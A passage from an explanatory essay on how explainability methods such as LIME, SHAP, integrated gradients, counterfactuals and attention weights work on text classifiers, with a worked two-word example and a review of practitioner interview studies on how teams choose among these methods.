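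Most of the newsrooms' objections concern explanations for readers, so they do not account for why engineers used explanation methods so little in their own debugging. Lack of time may be part of the reason, and so may the other ways they had of checking their systems.

### Dashboards, rules and manual checks

Some newsrooms used dashboards that showed more than lists of recommendations. At one organisation, editors could see which features influenced the model's output and look up why an article had attracted fewer young readers than they expected.

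Engineers also had simpler aids. One team converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that IT colleagues could tell a high score from a low one. Another investigated odd recommendations by looking at what the user and similar users had read. Some staff examined embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent each article's text. When one engineer plotted them, sports articles were easy to pick out, but everything else was "all over the place".

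Twelve of the 15 interviewees also mentioned business rules, which are hand-written limits on what the recommender can show. One recommender that matched articles by content had linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to something about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors could tell this was inappropriate without knowing why the model had made the link, and a rule can block such a pairing whatever its cause.

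However, a rule of this kind doesn't fix the cause of the mistake, so the model may still make a similar one that no rule covers. Checking a few users by hand also can't show how common a fault is. One product manager doubted that the team had a way to catch everything that might go wrong, and wasn't sure one existed.

News recommendation is only partly a language task. When a recommender relies on what similar readers clicked, an explanation of its output concerns reading habits and may not mention an article's words. The stakes are also lower, because a reader can ignore a poor suggestion more easily than a claimant can ignore a refusal. Readers' lack of enquiries is therefore weak evidence of what claimants want. Other projects are more likely to share the shortage of time and specialists.

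*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024) suggests that making tools available does not ensure that people use them. It reports interviews with ten people at Google who examine the text datasets behind language models. They generally did not appear to adopt the purpose-built tools available to them. But their job was to inspect data, so they may have had less need to explain a model's outputs.

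### Ten obstacles, and which of them stop a team

Dhaini and colleagues asked their interviewees about the challenges of using explainable models in practice and identified ten obstacles in six groups, drawing mainly on the industry participants. All 15 people in the study had used LIME or SHAP, another method that scores the words of a text, so none of these obstacles had kept them from explanation methods altogether. The study does not separate obstacles that prevent adoption from those that make methods less satisfactory. The last column of the table is inferred from the study's descriptions.

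| Group | Obstacle | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | No agreed terms, standards or guidelines | Lowers satisfaction |
| Concepts | Clients and colleagues don't understand explanations that are clear to experts | Lowers satisfaction |
| Concepts | Unclear what regulations require | Could delay or prompt adoption |
| Computing | High demands on memory and processing | Can stop adoption |
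| Computing | Explanations arrive too slowly for live use | Can stop adoption |
| Computing | Usual methods are infeasible for large language models | Can stop adoption |
| Performance | Models that are explainable by design often perform worse | Can stop adoption of those models |
| Evaluation | No agreed way to judge the quality of an explanation | Lowers satisfaction |
| Tools | Software that nobody maintains properly | Can stop small teams |
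| Language and domain | Poorer explanations outside English; users who don't know the subject | Lowers satisfaction |

The computing obstacles are the most likely to stop a team, because they can make a method impossible to run or too slow to be useful. A moderator dealing with a live chat could not wait a minute for an explanation, for example, though a claims handler might. The hardest obstacle to get around is the size of large language models, which makes the usual methods impractical, so a team has to choose a smaller model, find another method or do without explanations.

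The loss of performance may discourage a team from using a model that is explainable by design, but the team can still apply a post hoc method to a more accurate model. Many interviewees thought the trade-off mattered less in low-stakes applications, where performance is the main requirement. In medicine and law, they needed both performance and explainability.

Poorly maintained software makes adoption harder but not impossible. Hong and colleagues heard similar complaints that tools from academic research were not robust, did not fit into existing platforms or could not handle large datasets. A big company may have engineers who can repair such a tool, but a team of four generalists may give up on it.

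Most of the other obstacles appear after a team has started using a method. An engineer who can't judge LIME's scores has already adopted the method, though she may abandon it later. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of an NLP engineer who has to interpret explanations of decisions about medical texts, and note that people may disregard explanations they don't fully understand.

The people who had adopted explanation methods mostly complained about the methods, while the newsroom staff mostly talked about priorities and readers. Faster methods and better software would help with several of the obstacles in the table, but would do little to persuade a news organisation that thinks its readers don't want explanations.

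## How do the most used explanation methods work on text?

LIME and SHAP score the words of a text by removing some of them, running the model again and recording how its output changes. Integrated gradients scores the words using the slope of the model's output instead. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the text that would have received a different output, rather than scoring words.

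A two-word film review is enough to show how these methods differ. Suppose a model estimates f, the probability that a review is positive, and classifies the review as positive if f is above 0.5. The review is "not good", and the model gives it and its shortened versions these invented probabilities:

| Words left in the review | f |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

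On its own, "good" raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. But adding "good" after "not" lowers it by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, because "not good" is a clearer complaint than "not". A method that gives each word a single score has to combine these two effects.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated model on texts close to the one being explained, and the linear model's weights serve as the explanation. LIME needs only the complicated model's outputs, so the insurer could use it on a model rented from another company, as long as that company returned probabilities.

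*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software makes altered copies of a text, 5,000 by default. For each copy, the software draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words, picks that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It then runs the model on all the copies.

Each copy z also gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ, the width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. On text, this weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing. Finally, the software fits a linear model,

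g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. It chooses b and the w's to minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The user sees a list of words with their w's, usually limited to the few most important.

For "not good", let the full review have a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.2. With w₁ for "not" and w₂ for "good", the fit has to minimise

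(0.1 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5(0.4 − b − w₁)² + 0.5(0.9 − b − w₂)² + 0.2(0.5 − b)².

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

- 2.2b + 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.85
- 1.5b + 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.30
- 1.5b + w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.55

The solution is b = 0.85, w₁ = −0.59 and w₂ = −0.09, so both words lower the predicted score. For the full review, the linear model predicts 0.85 − 0.59 − 0.09 = 0.17, while the real model outputs 0.1. TechCorp's business users noticed this kind of mismatch in their chart.

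LIME gives sensible results on some models whose workings are already known, which is somewhat reassuring. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that it gives large scores to the words that decide the output of a simple decision tree. For a linear model, each word's score is roughly the model's weight for that word multiplied by the word's value in the input.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For text, the players are words, and the payoff is the change in the model's output between the empty text and the full one. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words.

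"Not good" has two orders. If "not" comes first, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.1, so "not" contributes −0.1 and "good" −0.3. If "good" comes first, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.1, so "good" contributes +0.4 and "not" −0.8. The averages are

- "not": (−0.1 − 0.8)/2 = −0.45
- "good": (−0.3 + 0.4)/2 = +0.05

and they add up to −0.40, which is 0.1 − 0.5. For a text of n words, the general formula is

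φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on these values. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores add up exactly to the output. Second, a missing word scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, that word's score does not fall, which is called consistency. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three, as the 0.17 above illustrates.

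Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a LIME-style regression produce Shapley values, a method they called Kernel SHAP. A copy with k of the n words left gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In the example, each single word gets 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5. The empty and full texts get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match 0.5 and 0.1 exactly. The single words alone would suggest scores of −0.1 and +0.4, but these add up to 0.3 and the total has to be −0.4. As the single words have equal weight, the fit takes 0.35 off each score, which again gives −0.45 and +0.05.

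Like LIME, SHAP in this form needs only the model's outputs, but computing exact values for n words requires an output for each of their 2ⁿ combinations. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives affect language models, and used Kernel SHAP on a sample of combinations because testing all 2¹⁰⁰ was infeasible. Sampling introduces some random error, which *Shapley Values* (2025) analyses mathematically.

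An analyst can also score larger pieces of text. *Shapley in Context* (2026) treats the sections of a company's risk disclosures as the players. A typical filing has about five, so the language model only has to score 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Another shortcut, available in the SHAP software library, arranges the words in a tree of groups and divides credit group by group. With a balanced tree, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of words. The resulting scores, called Owen values, can differ from ordinary Shapley values.

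### Why the sign of "good" flips

"Good" has a score of +0.05 from the Shapley calculation and −0.09 from the LIME-style fit. Both are averages of the same two effects, +0.4 without "not" and −0.3 with it. The Shapley calculation counts them equally. The LIME-style fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the full review, and its weights work out as 0.3 for the first effect and 0.7 for the second:

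- "good": 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.09
- "not": 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.59

Both calculations are correct because they measure different things. LIME describes the model's behaviour near the review as written, where deleting "good" would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Shapley values divide the whole change in probability from the empty text to the full review, including the effect of adding "good" when "not" is absent. A reader who sees only one of the scores would not learn that the effect of "good" depends on "not".

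A word's LIME score can change sign when the width σ changes. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose σ, and in one experiment the score for "came" changed from negative to positive as they increased it. The score for "good" in "not good" can also change sign. If all four versions of the text count equally, as they do with a very large width, the fit gives −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". With the software's default width, the versions with no, one and two words removed get weights of about 1, 0.50 and 0.0003, and the scores become −0.80 and −0.30. An engineer who reports a LIME score should therefore report the width too.

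### Integrated gradients

A gradient shows how fast a neural network's output changes as one of the numbers in a word's embedding changes. The gradient at the text being explained can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

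Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that represents the absence of any words, usually rows of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real text x and averages the gradients along the way. The score for number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered. Adding the scores across a word's row gives one score for the word.

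We can apply this to "not good" by pretending that each word has only one number, a for "not" and b for "good". Both numbers are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the review. One smooth function that matches the table is f = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab. Its gradient is −0.1 − 0.7b for "not" and 0.4 − 0.7a for "good". Along the straight path, a and b both average 0.5, so the scores are −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good".

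These scores match the Shapley values, but only because of the function chosen. Subtracting 0.6ab(1 − a) from the function leaves all four outputs in the table unchanged but changes the scores to −0.35 and −0.05. This is because integrated gradients depend on how the model behaves at points between real texts, such as half a "not".

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum to see whether the calculation has enough steps. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the difference, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They say the number of steps needed depends on how irregular the model is, not on the length of the text.

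The method's main practical limitation is that it needs access to the model's gradients. The insurer's engineers could use it on their own neural network but not on a rented model that returns only probabilities.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight path was the only one that always treated interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of conditions that do single out the method. Such proofs can help someone choose a method only if they care about its conditions. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method splits it equally.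 Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) expresses the search for one as

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ the changed one and y′ the output the user wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, a program increases λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

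For "not good", let d be the number of deleted words. Deleting "good" gives a score of 0.4, so the classification is still negative, while deleting "not" gives 0.9. The explanation is "without 'not', the model would have classified the review as positive". This is easy to understand, but it leaves out "good".

The formula suits quantities such as income better than words, which can't change by a small fraction. In the paper's own demonstration, which predicted law students' grades, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 even for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The fix was to run the search once with each permitted value and keep the closer result. Doing the same for text would take tens of thousands of searches for each word, because a word has that many possible replacements.

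An earlier method by Martens and Provost avoided the difficulty by only deleting words. It was used to find which words had led a model to classify a website as "adult". This kind of search needs only the model's outputs, but it cannot find useful additions, such as a plumber's report that would have helped the kitchen claim.

The changed text should also be something a person might write. Without that condition, a search may find a meaningless change that happens to change the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals were hard to produce, and that many techniques returned the nearest training example with the other outcome. For the kitchen claim, that example could be another customer's claim.

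A counterfactual can show that one factor affected a decision, but not that other factors had no effect. If changing a person's race changes the decision, the decision depended on race, but race may also have affected it when the counterfactual changes something else. Similarly, an explanation that the insurer would have paid if the leak had been sudden does not show that the surveyor's letterhead had no effect.

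### How the cost grows with length

The table compares how many times the model has to process a text, assuming every word is distinct. Each run also takes longer on a longer text.

| Method | Access needed | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default setting | Outputs | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs, with less stable scores |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 1,048,576 runs | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ runs |
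| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 steps | Usually 20–300 steps |
| Counterfactual, deleting one or two words | Outputs | Up to 210 runs | Up to 20,100 runs |

LIME runs the model on a fixed number of altered copies of a text, and 5,000 may be enough for a short review but too few for a long insurance claim. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores stabilize with enough copies, but the number that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice.

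In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested how well several methods could find a small set of words that preserved the model's confidence. Each method could use the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Trying random sets and keeping the best beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Random search has an advantage because it selects sets by the same measure used in the test. Still, searching directly for such a set may work better than taking the words with the highest LIME scores.

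### What does removing a word mean?

People rarely write reviews with random words missing, so a model has usually had little training on such texts. Its output for them may depend on accidents of training. In the example, the Shapley calculation uses the model's output for an empty review, 0.5. Suppose that engineers train the model again from a different random starting point, and the new version gives 0.8 for the empty review but the same outputs as before for everything else. The Shapley values become

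- "not": [(0.4 − 0.8) + (0.1 − 0.9)]/2 = −0.60
- "good": [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.1 − 0.4)]/2 = −0.10

"Good" now has a negative score, although the two versions agree on every review that anyone would write.

Hase and colleagues point out that replacing the words undoubtedly changed this model's output, so the new score describes the model's behaviour accurately. They object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this one misleads them because it partly reflects the model's random starting point.

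There are also several ways to remove a word. A program can delete it, replace it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero, or stop the rest of the network from attending to it. It can also fill the gap with likely words from a language model and average the results. *COFT* (2026), a method for making language models' reasoning fairer, uses masks because deletion changes the sentence's structure. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the word.

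Hase and colleagues compared all five options on two kinds of language model and two classification tasks. They removed the same random words with each option, up to 80% of the text, so any difference in the models' accuracy came from how the words were removed. Blocking attention and using mask tokens worked best. With one model, setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using mask tokens, and filling gaps with likely words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option.

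Software does not always follow these recommendations. LIME's standard text software deletes words. ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, also deletes them by default but lets the user insert a placeholder. In theory, SHAP averages the model's output over what the missing words might have been. The SHAP library's text tool instead inserts the model's mask token, or "…" if the model has none. Two engineers could report different SHAP scores for the same claim because they removed words differently.

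A more thorough remedy is to train the model on damaged texts. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of the words removed. Accuracy on damaged texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method then made little difference. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But only people who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and they cannot be sure that it entirely removes the influence of the random starting point.

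### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation without removing anything. Many language models compute them anyway, so someone with access to the model's internals can read them at almost no extra cost. In a simple network with one layer of attention, the weights αₜ combine the values vₜ computed from each word:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. If "not" had a weight of 0.7 and "good" 0.3, a reader would know how much of each word's value went into the mixture, but not whether the word raised or lowered the predicted probability. That depends on the values and on what later parts of the network do with them.

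*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compared attention weights with other explanations of a small sentiment classifier. For one review, every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted toward a negative classification. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" highest.

Lopardo and colleagues also recount a debate that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not match other measures of importance, and that quite different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the attention weights of a trained model separates them from the parameters they were trained with, so the test does not prove that attention is useless. Attention may be one explanation among several. Some researchers have found it quite reliable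 for grammatical tasks. For sentiment or insurance claims, it is better to treat the weights as a hint and check them with another method, especially because a large model has many sets of attention weights and the analyst must decide which to combine.

### Models that people can read directly

A small enough model can be explained without any of these methods. As Lundberg and Lee wrote, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A decision tree for the example could first check whether the review contains "good", then whether it contains "not". Its four end points would hold the four probabilities in the table. The explanation of "not good" is its path through the tree, where the review contains both "good" and "not", so the probability is 0.1. This path includes the interaction between the words, which a list of scores does not show.

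A logistic regression with one weight per word is just as readable, but it cannot reproduce the table. It adds the words' effects on the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as multiplying their effects on the odds. The empty review has odds of 1, "not" has odds of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and "good" has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying these gives odds of 6, so the model would classify "not good" as positive with a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

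An engineer could fix this by adding a weight of about −4.0 for the two words together, but would have to do the same for "hardly good", "not bad" and every other combination that matters. Each addition makes the model longer. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight.

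## How do a team's goals shape its choice of method?

A team's goal clearly affects how it uses an explanation, but has less effect on which method it chooses. Practitioners with different aims tend to use LIME and SHAP, partly because the software is easy to get and works on almost any text classifier. The word scores these methods produce can also serve several goals, so their popularity doesn't prove that teams choose badly.

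### What each goal demands

Someone who wants to reassure the claims handler needs an explanation she can read in a few seconds. Three highlighted phrases might be short enough, but separate scores for 200 words would not be. Calderon and Reichart warn that scoring every word of a long text can overwhelm end users. They suggest describing the text with a few concepts instead, which for the kitchen claim might be "late reporting" and "signs of gradual damage".

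The engineer who is looking for faults needs more detail, because the surveyor's letterhead might rank fourth. She also needs to know whether the letterhead matters in thousands of other claims, so computing time is important. Suppose her model can process 1,000 texts a second and she wants to explain 10,000 claims. With LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies per claim, that takes 50 million runs, or nearly 14 hours. Integrated gradients with 100 steps per claim would take under an hour, even if each step took three times as long as an ordinary run.

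The claimant needs reasons that apply to her own claim, and preferably a change that would help. A counterfactual explanation can identify such a change, but it may leave out something else that counted against her, so the insurer should also give her the main reasons for the refusal.

A researcher who hopes to discover something needs patterns across a whole collection of texts. One option is clustering, which groups texts that the model represents similarly. Another is probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a property of a text, such as its grammatical tense, from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the model has encoded the property but may not use it in its predictions. This is a serious weakness for an engineer but matters less to a scientist who only wants a hypothesis to test in a controlled experiment. Calderon and Reichart accept correlations for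 that purpose.

A compliance officer can use a diagnostic set, a collection of texts chosen to test one aspect of a model's behaviour. The set might contain pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name. She needs only the model's outputs to run this test.

The matches in the table follow from these requirements and from how the methods work. They are not the results of an experiment.

| Goal | What the explanation needs | Methods that fit | Main risk |
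|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure a user or client | A few plain reasons, quickly | Top few words from LIME or SHAP; a summary by concept | The reasons are plausible but unfaithful |
| Find faults | Faithful results for many cases | Integrated gradients; SHAP on a sample of cases; small edits that change the output | Too many scores for anyone to inspect |
| Answer a refused applicant | Specific reasons and realistic changes | Counterfactuals with the main reasons added; a small readable model | The suggested change isn't enough |
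| Discover patterns | Patterns across many texts | Averaged word scores; readable models; clustering; probing | The pattern exists only in the model |
| Check the treatment of groups | Comparable results for each group | Diagnostic sets; counterfactuals that change one characteristic | The test texts miss the problem |

### What people in language work use

The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues show little sign that people with different goals use different methods. Interviewees mentioned SHAP-based methods in eight of the 15 interviews, LIME in seven, and gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients in six. Three people mentioned other methods, namely attention-based scores, explainable word embeddings and decision trees.

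Dhaini and colleagues also report that "15 (100%)" used perturbation-based methods, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. The 15 may count mentions rather than people, because the column heading mentions both experts and occurrences. It also equals the sum of the eight and seven counted for the two methods. If 15 people had each used at least one of them, nobody could have used both, yet the accompanying text says that each person had used "either or both".

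LIME and SHAP were clearly the most common methods on either reading. The interviewees' motives varied more, but Dhaini and colleagues don't say which of them used LIME or SHAP, so readers can't check whether those who wanted to debug preferred one of the two.

Interviewees' use of the less common methods hints that goals play some part in the choice. They had mostly used these methods alongside LIME or SHAP, to get a different type of explanation or to compare results. The person who used decision trees to classify text worked in financial services, where explainability had been a main requirement. A readable model suits that requirement well, though this is only one person's case.

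The type of task may also explain the similar choices. Most of the projects interviewees described involved classification, such as detecting hate speech, depression or misinformation. A classifier gives a probability for each category, which is what LIME and SHAP need. Interviewees wanted existing software to cover more tasks because it supported only a fixed set of classification tasks. A team building a classifier will therefore find these tools ready to use, whatever its goal.

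### What 2,009 papers suggest

In a much larger study, Calderon and Reichart looked for the effect of goals in published research. They retrieved 14,676 papers by searching for phrases such as "NLP interpretability". They used a large language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 2,009 papers that dealt with language and used, proposed or discussed an interpretability method. They also used the model to label each paper's research field, type of method and other properties, such as whether the explanations were local or global.

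One of the two authors labelled a random sample of 100 papers by hand. Of the papers the language model had classified as relevant, 96% were relevant, and over 90% of its labels for each property were correct. The 96% doesn't measure how many relevant papers the model had excluded. Still, the labels seem accurate enough to show large differences between fields.

Calderon and Reichart treat people who publish in NLP mainly as developers, and people in other fields mainly as users who don't develop language models. The users took less interest in a model's internal components. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not use large language models, 10.6% of those in NLP studied what these components do, compared with 2.5% in other fields. LIME and SHAP were more common outside NLP (17.5% against 6.3%), as was clustering (16.9% against 3.4%).

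Some of these differences fit the researchers' goals. Neuroscientists often compare a language model's representations with brain activity, and 64% of their papers used probing. Only a quarter of their papers gave local explanations. About two-thirds of healthcare papers did, which makes sense if patients and therapists want to understand individual decisions.

The pattern is weaker in the social sciences. Calderon and Reichart say that researchers there prefer global explanations because they study social phenomena, but 57.7% of the papers in their social science group used local ones, almost the same as the 57.3% in NLP.

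Goals explain the popularity of LIME and SHAP outside NLP less well. Calderon and Reichart think easy-to-use software is probably the reason, and complain that many researchers choose methods for "the wrong reason", namely familiarity and good documentation. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the papers' labels don't record why anyone chose a method. LIME and SHAP also need no access to a model's internals, which helps a medical researcher who didn't build the model. And published papers are an imperfect guide to what hospitals and insurers do.

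### Two uses of word importance

A team's goals affect how it uses its scores more visibly than which method it chooses. Bhatt and colleagues describe two organisations that both used gradient-based word scores in text moderation, but the scores were for different people.

Organization A, which works with financial institutions, used integrated gradients to help flag malicious reviews. The method could highlight the word that contributed most to a flag, giving a human moderator a brief explanation of that one case to consider when deciding what to do.

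Organization E moderated posts on forums and similar platforms. Its quality assurance engineers wanted to find the smallest change to a post that would switch its classification between positive and negative. They ranked the words by the gradient of the model's output, then altered them in order of importance until the classification changed. They were particularly interested in posts that the model had classified wrongly.

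Suppose the model classifies the post "Great, another update that broke everything" as positive. The scores rank "Great" highest, so the engineers replace it with "So". If the model now classifies the post as negative, they have learned that one sarcastic word can make it misclassify a post. Otherwise, they try the next word.

Organization E's engineers partly check the scores as they use them, because they run the model again after each change. A moderator who sees a highlighted word has no such check. Organization A evaluated the explanations by completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output they explain, but complete scores may not help a moderator decide correctly.

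The two organisations therefore used related methods in ways that suited their goals, and neither needed a special method for moderators or engineers. A list of word scores can be cut to one highlighted word or used in full to guide further tests.

### When the suitable method doesn't work

Sometimes a team starts from its goal but finds the obvious method impractical. Bhatt and colleagues give an example from motor insurance, which is not a language application. Organization F wanted to show customers how it had priced premiums for similar drivers. It tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction.

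At one organisation, influence functions, which find influential training examples, were too slow to provide explanations to customers. When the organisation let the calculation finish, many of the influential examples were unusual drivers who affected everyone's predictions and were not similar to the customer. More than half the organisations in the study favoured influence functions, but only one had deployed them.

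A method can be too slow for text applications too. By default, LIME runs the model 5,000 times to explain one comment, which takes five seconds at 1,000 runs a second. A moderator with a fast-moving chat might do better with a gradient-based method. But if the moderation model belongs to an outside supplier that returns only probabilities, the team can't compute gradients and has to make LIME faster or explain fewer comments.

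A recent comparison suggests that engineers with access to a model's internals have good reason to consider methods other than SHAP. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of the methods it tested on sentiment, integrated gradients gave the most stable explanations. SHAP took more computation and was sensitive to how the text was represented. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a model's layers, took little computation but often emphasised words that mattered more to grammar than to sentiment.

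The paper also recommends integrated gradients because the highest scores went to words that express sentiment. That makes the explanations plausible, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a faulty model might rely on other words. Organization A had used a similar standard for its credit models, preferring Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Matching intuition is a sensible standard when the goal is to reassure people, but a team that uses it for debugging could reject the method that had found the fault.

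### When two methods disagree

Practitioners who use more than one explainability method have to decide what to do when the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between them.

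The data scientists were concerned when LIME and SHAP chose different features as the most important, ranked features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not mind that the two methods gave different numbers, since the numbers mean different things.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed when explaining a neural network that sorted 7,600 news sentences by topic. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. Agreement rose somewhat when they ignored the order. Two closely related gradient methods, for example, shared 61% of their top words.

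More recent work found that explanation methods also disagree on a newer model. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on medical abstracts. Methods that work in similar ways agreed most, but the average agreement score between SHAP and LIME was still only 0.31. Explanations were also less stable when the model was less confident, which is when a user might most want help.

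LIME and SHAP both work by removing words, so when a team compares them as a check, they may agree because they share a weakness. A gradient-based method would give a more independent comparison, if the team has access to the model's gradients.

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study of how people resolve disagreements between explanations, with 13 participants from universities and 12 from industry. The data were a table of seven facts about criminal defendants, not text. Participants saw pairs of explanations for a prediction that a defendant would reoffend, and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

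The researchers also asked about participants' own work. Fourteen people had met disagreements there:

- Seven had personal rules for choosing a method.
- Five gave no way of resolving the disagreement.
- Two suggested a measure such as fidelity to the model.

Respondents' personal rules for choosing a method included ease of implementation, sound theory, recent publication, ease of understanding and good documentation. Only ease of understanding has much to do with who will use the explanation. The answers came from 14 people, some of them academics, so the proportions are rough. But the answers are fairly direct evidence that convenience and reputation affect which explanation people rely on.

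A team with a clearer goal could settle some disagreements between explanation methods. LIME and Shapley values gave "good" opposite signs in the review "not good" because they measure different things, so an engineer who knows which she wants to measure can choose between them. But a clearer goal won't help if the methods disagree because of too few samples or an unsuitable way of removing words, and she would have to test for those problems separately.

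### Ten experts compare LIME and SHAP

Ease of understanding also influenced experts who compared the two methods on text. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection*, trained a classifier to find reports of shortcuts in a software system's overall design that would make it harder to maintain later. Ten senior software engineering researchers, out of 17 invited, rated LIME and SHAP explanations of the classifier's decisions from one to five.

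The experts rated LIME higher than SHAP on seven of the eight qualities. The largest gap was in accessibility, where LIME averaged 4.00 and SHAP 2.40. SHAP scored slightly higher on informativeness, with 3.50 against 3.30. Overall, five experts preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally good.

The near-even split suggests that some experts valued information over ease of use. One expert thought SHAP's chart would confuse people without machine learning expertise, but found that its highlighted text gave better insight into the model's decisions. The difference may come as much from how the software displays the scores as from the scores themselves. LIME's bar chart would presumably have been just as easy to read if it had shown Shapley values.

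The ratings are the experts' impressions, not tests of what caused the classifier's decisions, so LIME's higher average for causality (4.10, compared with 3.10 for SHAP) doesn't show that it is more faithful. The participants were researchers, so practitioners with deadlines or clients might have rated the methods differently.

Some highlighted words, such as "from" and "camel", seemed irrelevant to software design. Camel is one of the software projects whose reports were in the data. Sutoyo and colleagues regard such words as a limitation of explanation methods and suggest refining or filtering what the methods select. Doing so would make the explanations more reassuring. But if the classifier really does rely on a project's name, which only identifies where a report came from, an engineer would want to see that.

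### Goals or convenience?

Goals seem to influence whether people want local or global explanations, as the neuroscience and healthcare papers suggest. They also influence what teams do with the results, as the two moderation cases show. The choice between LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods seems to depend more on software, habit, cost and access than on goals.

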